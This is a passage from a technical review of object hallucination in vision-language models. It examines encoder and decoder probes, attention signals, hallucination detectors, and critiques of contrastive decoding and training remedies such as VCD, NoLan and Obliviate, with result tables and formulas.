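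*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), published in September, suggests that the value of a longer answer depends on how the model receives the visual evidence. It sorted the responses of eleven models into five groups by length, comparing each model only with itself:

| Evidence arrives | Shortest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one turn | 55.8% | 57.7% | 58.9% | 54.4% | 40.8% |
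| Over several turns | 49.3% | 48.4% | 46.5% | 44.7% | 41.0% |

Medium-length responses were the most accurate when the model received all the evidence in one turn. When the evidence came in pieces, accuracy fell steadily as responses got longer. The paper's explanation is that a model can use extra text to work through a complete scene, but the text doesn't help if the model never put the scene together.

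The paper recommends treating an unusually long answer as a warning sign rather than shortening all answers. *HalluCXR* (2026) found that length was a warning sign for chest X-ray answers too, except on short, targeted questions. But difficult questions probably lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, so neither result shows that writing less would make a model more accurate. One test would be to ask the same question about the same picture after texts of equal length containing accurate reasoning, mistaken reasoning or irrelevant material. If all three reduced accuracy equally, the cause would be length, whereas if only the mistaken reasoning did, it would be the content of the text.

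## Studies of the model's internals

If a model describes a fork on a bare tablecloth, the image vectors may not encode that the tablecloth is bare, or they may encode it and the decoder writes "fork" anyway. A better encoder would help in the first case but do little in the second. Because both failures produce the same answer, several groups have examined models' internals to find out which is more common.

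### Testing the encoder alone

*NoLan* starts from the questions in POPE's random version that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong. The researchers gave the same photographs to the model's vision encoder, a version of CLIP, without the decoder. CLIP also has a text encoder, trained so that a picture and a matching caption get similar vectors. They turned each question into a caption such as "A photo of a fork" and compared the picture's vector v with the caption's vector t:

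cosine similarity = (v · t) / (|v| × |t|)

Counting a high value as "present" and a low one as "absent" gave the right answer to 83.0% of the questions that the full model had got wrong. *NoLan* concludes that the encoder can detect whether an object is there and that the errors come mainly from the decoder.

The other published scores weaken this conclusion. Precision was 83.7% and recall 98.3%. If a positive means "present", as it does in POPE, the three figures together imply that about 82% of these questions were about objects that were in the picture. Most of LLaVA's errors in this sample therefore came from denying objects that were present, which the narrow definition of object hallucination excludes. Answering "present" every time would have scored about 82%, almost as much as the encoder. The encoder was right on only about 15% of the questions about absent objects.

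The test is good evidence that the encoder registers many real objects that the full model reports as absent. It doesn't show that the encoder could detect that a fork was missing when LLaVA reported one. If anything, the encoder tended to make the same mistake, although a stricter threshold might have changed that. LLaVA also lacks CLIP's text encoder, so its decoder may find it harder to use information that is easy to extract with that text encoder.

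### Comparing predictions with and without the image

The second test in *NoLan* compares the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives to the next token when it has the image with those its decoder gives from the text alone. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, p and q, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) × log( p(w) / q(w) )

The sum runs over all possible tokens w. If the model gives "yes" 90% with the image and 60% without it, and "no" the rest, the divergence is about 0.23. If the image makes no difference, it is zero. Swapping p and q changes the result, so *NoLan* reports both directions, along with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version:

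| LLaVA's answer | D(with‖without) | D(without‖with) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.20 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Wrong | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The image changed the prediction much less when the answer was wrong. In one example, a picture showed Snow White with six dwarfs, but LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote "seven" whether or not it was given the picture.

This is what we would expect if the decoder ignored a clear picture, but also if the picture was too unclear to shift the odds much. The comparison shows that the prior has more influence on wrong answers, but not why the image failed to correct it. (*NoLan* also uses the comparison as a remedy, a form of contrastive decoding.)

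### Evidence the decoder has but doesn't use

A more direct approach is to look for the right answer in the image vectors as they pass through the decoder. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about an object's colour, material or shape, using the logit lens. The decoder's last step converts a vector into a score for every word, and the logit lens applies that step to vectors from earlier layers. An image vector from a yellow car might then score high for "yellow". The image vectors come before the question and can't draw on anything after them, so the question's wording can't affect these scores.

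The measure for each image vector inside the object's bounding box was the share of rival words, such as other colours, that scored below the right one. A simple classifier, called a probe, combined these shares across the layers to detect whether the evidence was there. On more than 6,000 images, it found the evidence for 84.4% of the questions that LLaVA-1.6-7B got wrong and 70.0% of those that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong.

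A probe can also report evidence that isn't there. To allow for this, Veikherman and colleagues ran it again on versions of the images in which the relevant part was harder to make out. If m is the share of errors for which the probe finds nothing in the original image, and n the share for which it finds nothing in the degraded one, then

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − m/n

For LLaVA, m is 15.6% and the published lower bound is 77.5%, which corresponds to an n of about 69%. The probe therefore still indicated evidence in about three in ten degraded images. With a perfect probe and a fully hidden object, n would be 100% and the bound would equal the estimate. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

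They also increased the decoder's attention to the region containing the object. The share of errors this corrected was twice as large when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't, so the probe seems to measure something the decoder can use.

These results are strong for errors about real objects, but it's unclear how far they apply to invented ones. The encoder can represent a red traffic light that is in the image, but when the model invents a fork, the encoder has only the tablecloth to represent. The probe also received the object's location and a short list of possible answers, while the model has to find the object itself.

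Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six models by blurring the part of the image a question was about. In 40% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the test, the next-token probabilities hardly changed. Using 83 such cases, Zhang trained a probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clear ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases.

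Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between what the encoder registers and what the decoder uses. But guessing would be right half the time, so an encoder that carried no information would still show a gap of 0.4 or more. Detecting blur is also easier than recognising a blurred object, and an answer that stays the same under blur may be correct. Insensitivity to the image is linked to more errors on some tests but not on others. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% wrong among the fifth of questions least affected by blur and none wrong among the fifth most affected. On MMVP, another test of perception, it got 15% wrong among the least affected and 25% wrong among the most affected.

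### Evidence that the image vectors are at fault

*Beyond Language Priors*, which degraded LLaVA-1.5's visual input as described earlier, measured the effect on POPE accuracy. The unmodified model averaged 84.2%. Noise, lower resolution and a weaker encoder reduced this to between 73.9% and 82.2%. A stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%, removing only about one error in seven, though faulty labels limit how much any encoder could help.

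The same researchers found that tiny changes to an image's pixels could turn a right answer into a hallucination, and they concluded that the visual representations are fragile. However, they chose the changes by working backwards from the model's final answer, so the weakness could be in the decoder as well.

*Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective* (2025) compares encoders more broadly. It reports that the choice of encoder significantly affects hallucination, and that CLIP captures fine detail less well than DINOv2, an encoder designed mainly for vision. This should affect small objects most, and the ROPE results suggest that rare objects may also be harder to recognise. But a weakness in the encoder doesn't always cause an error. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three models built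 on CLIP and found that the decoder could largely compensate when image vectors carried less information about the surrounding parts of the image.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, tried to tell whether hallucinated objects in free descriptions came from something unclear in the picture or from the language prior. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs, masked the patches that received the most attention when it named an absent object, and had it write the description again. In about two thirds of cases the model no longer named the object, and they attributed these hallucinations to something unclear in the picture, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model had called a bowl. In the other third, the model still named the object and its attention moved elsewhere, as with a microwave in a kitchen that didn't have one. They attributed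 these cases to the language prior.

This two-to-one split towards unclear vision seems to contradict *NoLan*, which studied the same family of models but used yes-or-no questions, where most of the models' errors were denials of real objects. The split is approximate because masking part of a picture can change the text before the object's word, and that change alone may make the word disappear. At least for this model, the results suggest that neither cause accounts for nearly all the invented objects.

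### How attention to the image changes

Many researchers have used image attention as a simpler sign of whether a model is relying on the picture. In *IKOD*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured it in eight models as they described 500 COCO photographs. For each token, the researchers added up the attention weights on the image vectors, then averaged the totals over all of the decoder's attention heads and layers. They divided each answer into 20 equal parts. Between the first part and the last, image attention fell by 53% in InternVL3, 80% in LLaVA-OneVision and amounts in between in five other models. It fell by only 26% in InstructBLIP, which condenses each image into 32 vectors.

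Some of this decline is just arithmetic. A head gives each earlier vector a raw score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of vector j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

Every new word adds a term to the sum that normalizes attention. If the image vectors contribute 3 and the text contributes 7, image attention is 30%. If more text raises the text's contribution to 17, image attention falls to 15%, although the scores of the image vectors haven't changed.

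Jana, Mittal and Singh avoided this problem in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) by averaging the raw scores. They took about 3,000 object words from 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and sorted them into nine equal groups by score. About 28% of the words in the group with the least attention to the image named absent objects, compared with 9% to 12% in groups with more attention.

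Comparing the groups does not establish that low attention causes hallucination, because they mix words from all parts of the captions, and late words may have both lower scores and more errors for other reasons. The *IKOD* results are another reason for caution. Absent objects came 5 to 22 percentage points later in the caption than real ones, but their image attention was only 0.1% to 9.7% lower, a small difference compared with the fall of more than half over the whole answer.

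### Comparing words in the same position

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of word position directly, using LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 5,000 photographs. Averaged over all words, attention to the image was higher for real objects than for absent ones. At most individual positions, however, it was as high or higher for absent objects.

A made-up example shows how both can be true:

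| | Attention when early | Attention when late | Share mentioned early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.28 |
| Absent objects | 0.32 | 0.22 | 20% | 0.24 |

Words for absent objects receive more attention than words for present objects, both early and late in the generated text. But most words for absent objects come late, when all words receive less attention, so their average over the whole text is lower than that of words for present objects. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

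Repetition has a similar effect. Models tend to mention a real object several times and an absent one only once, and first mentions receive more image attention than later ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in image attention between real and absent objects largely disappeared. The masking study also found no systematic difference in the layers where attention to the image was strongest. Both studies used LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model behind the 28% figure, so the amount of attention to the image is probably not the main reason that model invents objects.

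Where the attention falls may be more informative. Li and colleagues' 2026 paper on attention distraction found that a model's attention was more scattered across the image when the model named an absent object. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports the same pattern. Scatter can also reflect an object's size, since a large sofa covers many patches. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a segmentation program to group the patches by kind of object before measuring scatter, and still found more of it for absent objects. On yes-or-no questions about absent objects, however, *Beyond Language Priors* found that attention was more concentrated when the model wrongly said "yes" than when it correctly said "no", as if the model had mistaken something in the picture for the object.

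Even attention to the right part of an image doesn't prove that the decoder used the information there. An attention weight only sets how much of a vector enters the calculation, and that vector may contain little useful information. In *Not Blind but Silenced*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models single-colour images, which contain no objects, and found that some image vectors still received a lot of attention. They argue that such patterns are a symptom of hallucination, not its cause.

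### Changing attention and internal states

If low image attention causes hallucination, raising it should help. Jana and colleagues set a minimum for the average raw score. Whenever LLaVA-1.5-7B fell below it, they added the smallest change to the decoder's internal vector that would restore it:

change = (minimum − h) × g / |g|²

Here h is the current score and g is its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. With greedy decoding, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 47.8% to 40.0%, while coverage fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. In Qwen-VL-Chat, the share fell from 46.6% to 40.8% and coverage rose.

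The decoder uses the edited vector for everything it computes at that layer, so the edit affects more than attention to the image. It also changes what information from the current word is available when the model generates later words. The experiment shows that the edit reduces hallucination, but not that attention is the reason.

Other ways of raising attention to the image have had mixed results. PAI, an older method, amplifies this attention and subtracts predictions made without the image. In tests by Jana and colleagues, it lowered the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object from 47.8% to 44.3%, but raised Qwen-VL-Chat's from 46.6% to 49.0%. Zohrabi and colleagues got a much larger reduction with PAI on LLaVA, from 51.6% to 34.5%. The two studies used different settings, so a single trial is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

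Forcing attention onto the image, as PAI does, can also introduce errors. PAI made LLaVA add a giraffe statue and a boat to its description of a picture of people flying kites. In a bathroom scene, it made the model repeat that there was one sink on the left and another on the right, and then say the same about toilets. These errors suggest that low attention to the image isn't the only cause of hallucination.

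Xiao and colleagues edited the content of the image vectors rather than the attention they received. They pasted an out-of-place object, such as a car on a football pitch, into the background and compared the image vectors before and after. They then mixed the features that stayed stable into the decoder's middle layers. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 48.3% to 40.4%. But the method also changes the final word scores in a way that resembles contrastive decoding, so the edit to the middle layers may account for only part of the improvement. *VIB-Probe* (2026) instead reduces the influence of a few attention heads that its detector links to hallucination.

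### How well internal signals detect absent objects

A signal can be useful for detecting hallucinations even if it doesn't cause them. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks an absent object as more suspect than a real one. Chen and colleagues at Princeton compared seven detectors with a word's relative position in the caption. The table shows four of them:

| Model | Token probability | Image reading | Image–word similarity | Image attention | Position only |
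|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.4% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 81.1% | 84.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.2% | 74.8% | 82.8% | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 81.1% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 64.3% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 81.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.5% | 69.1% | 64.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.4% | 69.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

"Image reading" uses the logit lens to look for the object's word in the image vectors. "Image–word similarity" compares the word's vector with those of the image. In the three older models, position did at least as well as any of these detectors. In the three newer ones, the best detector beat position by three to eight points, so internal signals help there, but no single detector was best for all three.

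The Princeton team also tested whether the detectors were really measuring a word's position. They removed the sentences before an object's word, which made the word appear earlier, or replaced them with irrelevant text, which left it in roughly the same place. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained about 93% of the change in the image-attention score and 98% of the change in PAS, a score that measures attention to the model's own earlier words. When the team replaced the picture with a blank grey one but kept the caption, both detectors worked almost as well as before. When they asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, both detectors performed at close to chance.

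*PAS* (2025) suggests that a word is likely to be a hallucination if it depends heavily on the model's earlier text. In *Seeing Or Guessing?*, a news release from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers developed the score, Clark (2026) says it could eventually support reliability checks in medical imaging. However, a medical report that began with small abnormalities would be much like the case in which the score failed.

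Combining signals works better than using one alone. The Princeton team combined all seven detectors with position and reached an AUROC of 89% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 83% for a word's absolute position alone. Token probability contributed to this result despite being weak by itself.

*HaloProbe* treats the problem as one of updating a prior. One network estimates from the word's position and repetition how likely the object is to be real (g), and a second estimates it from internal signals, after training on data in which position and repetition don't help (f). The combined probability is

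p(real) = f × g / [ f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g) ]

If g is 70% and f is 40%, the result is about 61%. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this detector had an AUROC of 93.5% and an accuracy of 90.0%, compared with an accuracy of about 84% from calling every object real. The published precision and recall imply that it caught about 60% of the absent objects and wrongly flagged about 4% of the real ones.

Zohrabi and colleagues then had GPT-5 delete the flagged objects from the captions. With greedy decoding, the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.6% to 17.6%. It fell from 24.8% to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL and from 31.6% to 16.6% for InternVL3.5, with little change in a score that also counts coverage. Much of the benefit came from position and repetition, which are not internal to the model. Averaged across three decoding methods, LLaVA's share was 19.4% with the full system, 36.1%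 without position and repetition, and 22.0% without the detailed attention signals.

Detectors that work on captions may not work on short answers, where a word's position gives no clue. Wen, Chen and colleagues tested the image-attention score on both in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026). For InternVL-2.5-4B, its AUROC was 82.5% on captions but 62.5% on POPE. Their own detector measures how sharply attention shifts between layers and how much the word's probability drops when the attended region is masked. Across three models, it scored 83% to 87% on captions. On POPE it scored 81% to 83%, the same range as a simpler measure, the spread of the model's token probabilities.

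Results for the same detector can also differ widely between studies. The image–word similarity score had an AUROC of 83.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions in the Princeton study and 52.9% in Wen and colleagues' tests, both on COCO photographs. Anyone planning to use one of these detectors would need to test it on their own model and task. Nearly all the published figures come from freely downloadable models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, because the methods need attention weights or internal vectors, which developers of the leading commercial models don't normally provide.

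## Trials of remedies and what they show about causes

A remedy can test what causes hallucination, while detectors show which signals accompany it. If the language prior makes models name absent objects, weakening the prior should reduce hallucination. The test works only if the remedy changes the supposed cause and nothing else that affects the score. A program that deleted every object from a description would eliminate hallucination without revealing anything about its cause. Less drastic remedies can also lower the score just by making models name fewer objects, so a hallucination score means little without the coverage and length of the answers.

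### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding tries to weaken the language prior without retraining the model. At each step the model runs twice, once on the real input and once on a spoiled one, such as the same photograph covered in noise. The spoiled run should reflect mostly the prior, so subtracting its scores should leave what the picture contributes. For each possible token,

new score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × spoiled score

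where α sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. Suppose a model answers "Is there a fork in the image?" about a plate with no fork:

| Answer | Normal score | Spoiled-image score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.4 = 1.6 |
| No | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.0 |

If "yes" and "no" are the only two possible answers, the normal scores give "yes" a probability of 62%. The new scores give it 40%, so the answer changes to "no".

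The correction helps here because the noise made the model more likely to answer "yes". If noise makes the model more likely to answer "no", the subtraction pushes it toward "yes". With normal scores of 1.5 for "yes" and 2.0 for "no", and spoiled scores of 1.0 and 2.4, the new scores are 2.0 and 1.6. The model's answer about the fork changes from a correct "no" to a wrong "yes".

Three widely used methods subtract the token scores a model produces from a degraded input from its normal scores, and they differ in how they degrade the input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector". Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image vectors that seem least important in the decoder's early layers. To stop the subtraction from promoting nonsense words, all three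 also apply a cutoff called the adaptive plausibility constraint, which excludes any token whose normal probability is below a set fraction, often 10%, of the most likely token's.

### Two side effects that raise POPE scores

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that these methods score well on POPE because of two side effects unrelated to hallucination. The first is a general shift towards "yes". When they gave LLaVA-1.5-7B only the noisy images from POPE's random version, it answered "yes" to 28% of the questions, against 39% with the clean images. The noise made the model deny more objects rather than invent more, so subtracting the noisy-image scores pushed answers towards "yes".

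This shift helped on the random version because half of the correct answers are "yes" and the model had been giving that answer too rarely. On adversarial questions about photographs from GQA, where the model already answered "yes" 54% of the time, VCD raised that share to 63% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

To check this explanation, Yin and colleagues tested two sham remedies. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO photographs with greedy decoding. The false "yes" rates are the share of absent objects that the model said were present, calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers:

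| Method | Accuracy, random | False "yes", random | Accuracy, adversarial | False "yes", adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 2.1% | 83.6% | 9.0% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 7.8% | 81.9% | 21.2% |
| SID | 87.9% | 4.5% | 82.3% | 15.6% |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 2.6% | 83.7% | 10.3% |
| Close calls changed to "yes" | 89.6% | 4.6% | 83.6% | 16.5% |

The shams did about as well as the real methods. The false "yes" rates are even stronger evidence against VCD, which nearly quadrupled them on the random version while its accuracy rose. Accuracy rose because the model recognised more of the objects that were present, with recall rising from 76% to 85%. That is a benefit, but VCD made object hallucination worse under the narrow definition.

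The second side effect comes from the cutoff. Many trials compare contrastive decoding with random sampling, which sometimes picks an answer with a low probability. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about a mobile phone that wasn't there. Sampling would get this wrong about one time in eleven. A cutoff at 10% of the top answer's probability would exclude any answer below 9.1%, including "yes", so the model would always answer "no", just as it would with greedy decoding.

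Yin and colleagues applied the cutoff alone to three models on the GQA questions. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 points for full VCD. By these figures, the cutoff accounts for between half and nine tenths of the gain, depending on the model and version, though Yin and colleagues conclude that it accounts for nearly all of it.

Contrastive decoding did no better on descriptions. With greedy decoding and no remedy, 21.6% of captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID. The comparison doesn't include coverage or caption length.

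### Whether the correction responds to hallucination

Yin and colleagues studied the models' answers. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the internal vectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B as it answered 9,000 POPE questions. By the eighth of the decoder's 32 layers, a simple classifier could detect from these vectors whether the object was in the picture. By layer 12, another could predict whether the model would answer that an absent object was present.

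A correction aimed at hallucination should use this information to push wrong "yes" answers towards "no" more than right ones. Bendre and colleagues measured how far each method moved the "yes" score relative to the "no" score. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong "yes" got a stronger push towards "no" than a randomly chosen right one (the AUC), where chance is 0.5:

| Method | AUC | Average shift, wrong "yes" | Average shift, right "yes" | Wrong "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" |
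|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's AUC is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the method pushed almost every hallucinated answer in the wrong direction. ICD pushed in the right direction on average, but only by 0.17. A push that small would rarely change an answer, because the model's typical preference for "yes" over "no" was 3.16 on the same scale.

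The subtraction fails partly because the spoiled run reflects more than the prior. It still contains much of the information about whether the object is there, and the subtraction largely cancels that information out. To check that their test could detect a useful correction, Bendre and colleagues built one from the classifier's estimates of whether the object was present, and it scored 0.885.

They also replaced each method's correction with a constant, adding the same amount to the "yes" score for every question. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.0% for VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID. They chose that constant using the same questions, which slightly favours it. But using VCD's own average shift as the constant also raised VCD's accuracy, to 86.5%, so the variation in its correction from question to question was making it worse.

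#### Captions and random noise

For descriptions, Bendre and colleagues compared the methods with both sampling and greedy decoding on 500 COCO photographs. The table shows the share of captions that mention an absent object:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
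| Sampling with the cutoff alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding was best for all three models, although it is the simplest method and needs only one run. There are no figures for coverage or length, so the captions could differ in how much they describe.

They then replaced the contrastive correction with random noise of the same average size and spread, and kept the cutoff. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, 51.4% of captions mentioned an absent object when noise replaced VCD's correction, and 51.5% when it replaced SID's. Both rates were clearly lower than VCD's, about equal to SID's, and slightly lower than the 53.4% with the cutoff alone. Random noise is unlikely to make captions more accurate, so differences of two points in this table are probably due to chance.

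#### Where the case is weaker

The evidence against VCD is strong, but SID's AUC of 0.691 suggests that its correction contains some information about hallucination. Bendre and colleagues dismiss this because hallucination status explains less than 3% of the variation in SID's shifts. That figure is low partly because hallucinations were rare, at 261 of 3,714 "yes" answers. If hallucinated and correct answers were equally common and the shifts followed a bell curve, the same AUC would correspond to about 11%.

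They also report that all three methods raised the scores of most of the absent objects that appeared in the captions. But raising a word's score makes it more likely to appear in a caption, so this sample is biased. A fairer comparison covers the ten most likely words at each step, whether or not the model wrote them. In that comparison, SID favored real objects over absent ones in all three models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average change in score was 0.505 for real objects and −0.193 for absent ones. VCD changed the scores of both by almost the same amount. SID may therefore do a little of what its designers intended, although greedy decoding still gave better captions.

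The analysis of internal layers also covers only one model, and an old one.

### NoLan as a counterexample

The idea of subtracting the prior still has supporters. *NoLan* (February 2026) isn't a reply to these critiques, but it makes a case for a better version of the method. Its spoiled run has no image at all, so nothing about the picture can cancel out. It also criticises earlier methods for treating the prior as equally strong for every token. NoLan-Plus, the full version, subtracts more when the image has changed the prediction less:

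α = 0.8 × [1 + tanh(1/γ)]

Here γ is the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the predictions with and without the image. Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1, α is always between 0.8 and 1.6. In practice it may vary little, since α would be about 1.45 at the average divergence that *NoLan* reports for right answers on POPE and about 1.59 at the average for wrong answers.

On POPE's random version, NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's precision from 92.1% to 97.3% and its recall from 72.8% to 76.1%, compared with a baseline of random sampling. A simple shift towards "yes" would normally raise recall but lower precision, so the rise in both looks like a good answer to the first objection. However, Yin and colleagues got almost the same accuracy from the same model with plain greedy decoding. They reported 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.6% on the random, popular and adversarial versions,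 compared with 87.0%, 85.6% and 83.6% for NoLan-Plus. The share of "yes" answers on the random version was about 39% in both cases.

*NoLan* also reports that its method concentrates the model's predictions more on a few tokens, and presents this as greater confidence. This would also make sampling behave like greedy decoding. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the simplest explanation for their near-identical results is that NoLan's gain on this model comes from removing randomness from sampling.

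The results for a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, are more worrying. NoLan-Plus raised accuracy from 83.7% to 88.6% and recall from 67.9% to 83.7%, but lowered precision from 99.2% to 92.9%. These figures imply that, of 1,500 questions about absent objects, the model wrongly answered "yes" to about 8 without NoLan-Plus and about 96 with it. The simpler version, with α fixed at 1, lowered precision only to 98.4% and still raised recall to 76.1%.

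On MMHal-Bench, a test with 96 open-ended questions, NoLan-Plus lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that contained hallucinations from 76% to 68%. These hallucinations include errors in counting, attributes and relations, and the scores don't separate accuracy from answer length. The method also took 37% more time per token than ordinary decoding.

### Training on better captions and preferences

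A training remedy can be a better test of causes if it changes only the data. If captions with too much detail teach models to guess, removing them from the training data should reduce hallucination. When *Less is More* did this for LLaVA-7B, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell, but the model's descriptions also became shorter and covered fewer of the objects present, which explains part of the improvement.

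Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. A common method, direct preference optimization, compares the model's probabilities p with those from before training, p₀, and tries to increase

log[p(better) / p₀(better)] − log[p(worse) / p₀(worse)]

Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The result depends on who or what decides which answer is better, and on any other differences between the answers.

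Han and colleagues let the model judge itself, using the finding that it often denies objects it has just described. Their program generates three descriptions of each photograph, turns each object into a question such as "Is there a knife in the image?", and puts the questions to the same model. The description with fewer "no" answers becomes the preferred one. Their comparison on AMBER covers several ways of training LLaVA-1.5-7B:

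| Training | Absent share of named objects | Coverage | Answers with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.8% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| Preferences from people (LLaVA-RLHF) | 9.1% | 51.8% | 44.5% |
| Less training against stopping (*Less is More*) | 5.7% | 50.7% | 24.4% |
| Judgements by a larger model (RLAIF-V) | 3.0% | 51.4% | 16.4% |
| The model's own "no" answers (Han and colleagues) | 2.0% | 50.2% | 10.3% |

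Ranking descriptions by their number of "no" answers favours short ones. A description with 20 objects and two errors would rank below one with five objects and one error, although its error rate is half as high. Han and colleagues tried ranking by the error rate instead but got worse results.

Even so, the table suggests that their model didn't improve mainly by saying less. If we combine the averages for coverage and absent objects, the model named about 8% fewer objects than the original, and roughly three quarters of those it dropped were absent. Newer models improved less. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the absent share fell from 7.9% to 5.5%, but coverage also fell, from 63.1% to 59.7%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of answers with an absent object fell only from 26.6% to 25.2%.

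The training also seems to have made LLaVA-1.5-7B more likely to answer "no" in general. It correctly answered "no" to 91.7% of AMBER's existence questions about absent objects, up from 71.5%, but its accuracy on questions about relations fell from 73.9% to 64.5%. When it answered "no" to a relation question, it was right only 54.5% of the time, down from 72.0%.

In this trial, the preference signal came from the model's own answers, with no corrected captions or better encoder. The result therefore supports the earlier evidence that LLaVA-1.5-7B often has enough visual information to avoid such errors. It isn't clear whether training reduced the model's reliance on the language prior or just made it less likely to name objects.

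### Changing one part of the model

Li and colleagues tried to change only the output layer, which converts the final vector into a score for every token, because they concluded that the error arises mainly there. They had trained simple classifiers to detect objects from LLaVA's internal vectors, then tested them on the POPEv2 pictures in which a black patch covers an object. Even at the decoder's last layer, the classifiers were right about 95% of the time, while the model's own answers were right only 81% of the time.

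Their remedy, Obliviate, therefore retrains only this layer, about 2% of the model's parameters. The model describes its training photographs again, and a program finds phrases that mention objects not in the photograph, such as "and a dining table". Training makes these phrases less likely, while continued training on the original captions is meant to preserve the model's ability to describe pictures.

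On POPEv2, the share of covered objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly denied rose from 49% to 84%. But the published scores imply that it also recognised fewer of the uncovered objects, with correct "yes" answers to the original photographs falling from 95% to 82%. Overall accuracy still rose from 72% to 83%. Adding a constant to the "no" score might have achieved some of this, and would have been a useful control.

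In free descriptions, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that mentioned an absent object fell from 46.7% to 34.7%. In the same comparison, the share was 47.4% with VCD, and 39.9% and 48.1% with two kinds of preference training. The effect nearly disappeared in newer models, where the share fell from 15.7% to 15.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 15.4% to 15.2% for Qwen2-VL-72B. Li and colleagues report neither coverage nor answer length for these descriptions, although the answers were rated slightly more informative.

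Obliviate's success doesn't prove that the output layer caused the errors, because changing that layer can compensate for a fault anywhere earlier in the model. A comparison in LLaVA-NeXT-7B provides stronger evidence. Retraining only the output layer raised the POPEv2 F1 score from 81.9% to 83.4%, while retraining the whole model lowered it to 80.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that retraining every layer disrupts the model's ability to write. If so, the output layer would be a convenient place to intervene whether or not it caused the errors.

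Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From Suppression to Repair*, change the decoder's internal vectors while it writes. Other methods remove the components of these vectors that are linked to hallucination, but Zhao and colleagues argue that the same components can carry useful information. Their method, ResOT, uses 5,000 photographs with one accurate and one hallucinated description each. It learns how the vectors for the two kinds of description differ, then moves each new vector part of the way towards the accurate kind:

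new vector = old vector + a × (target − old vector)

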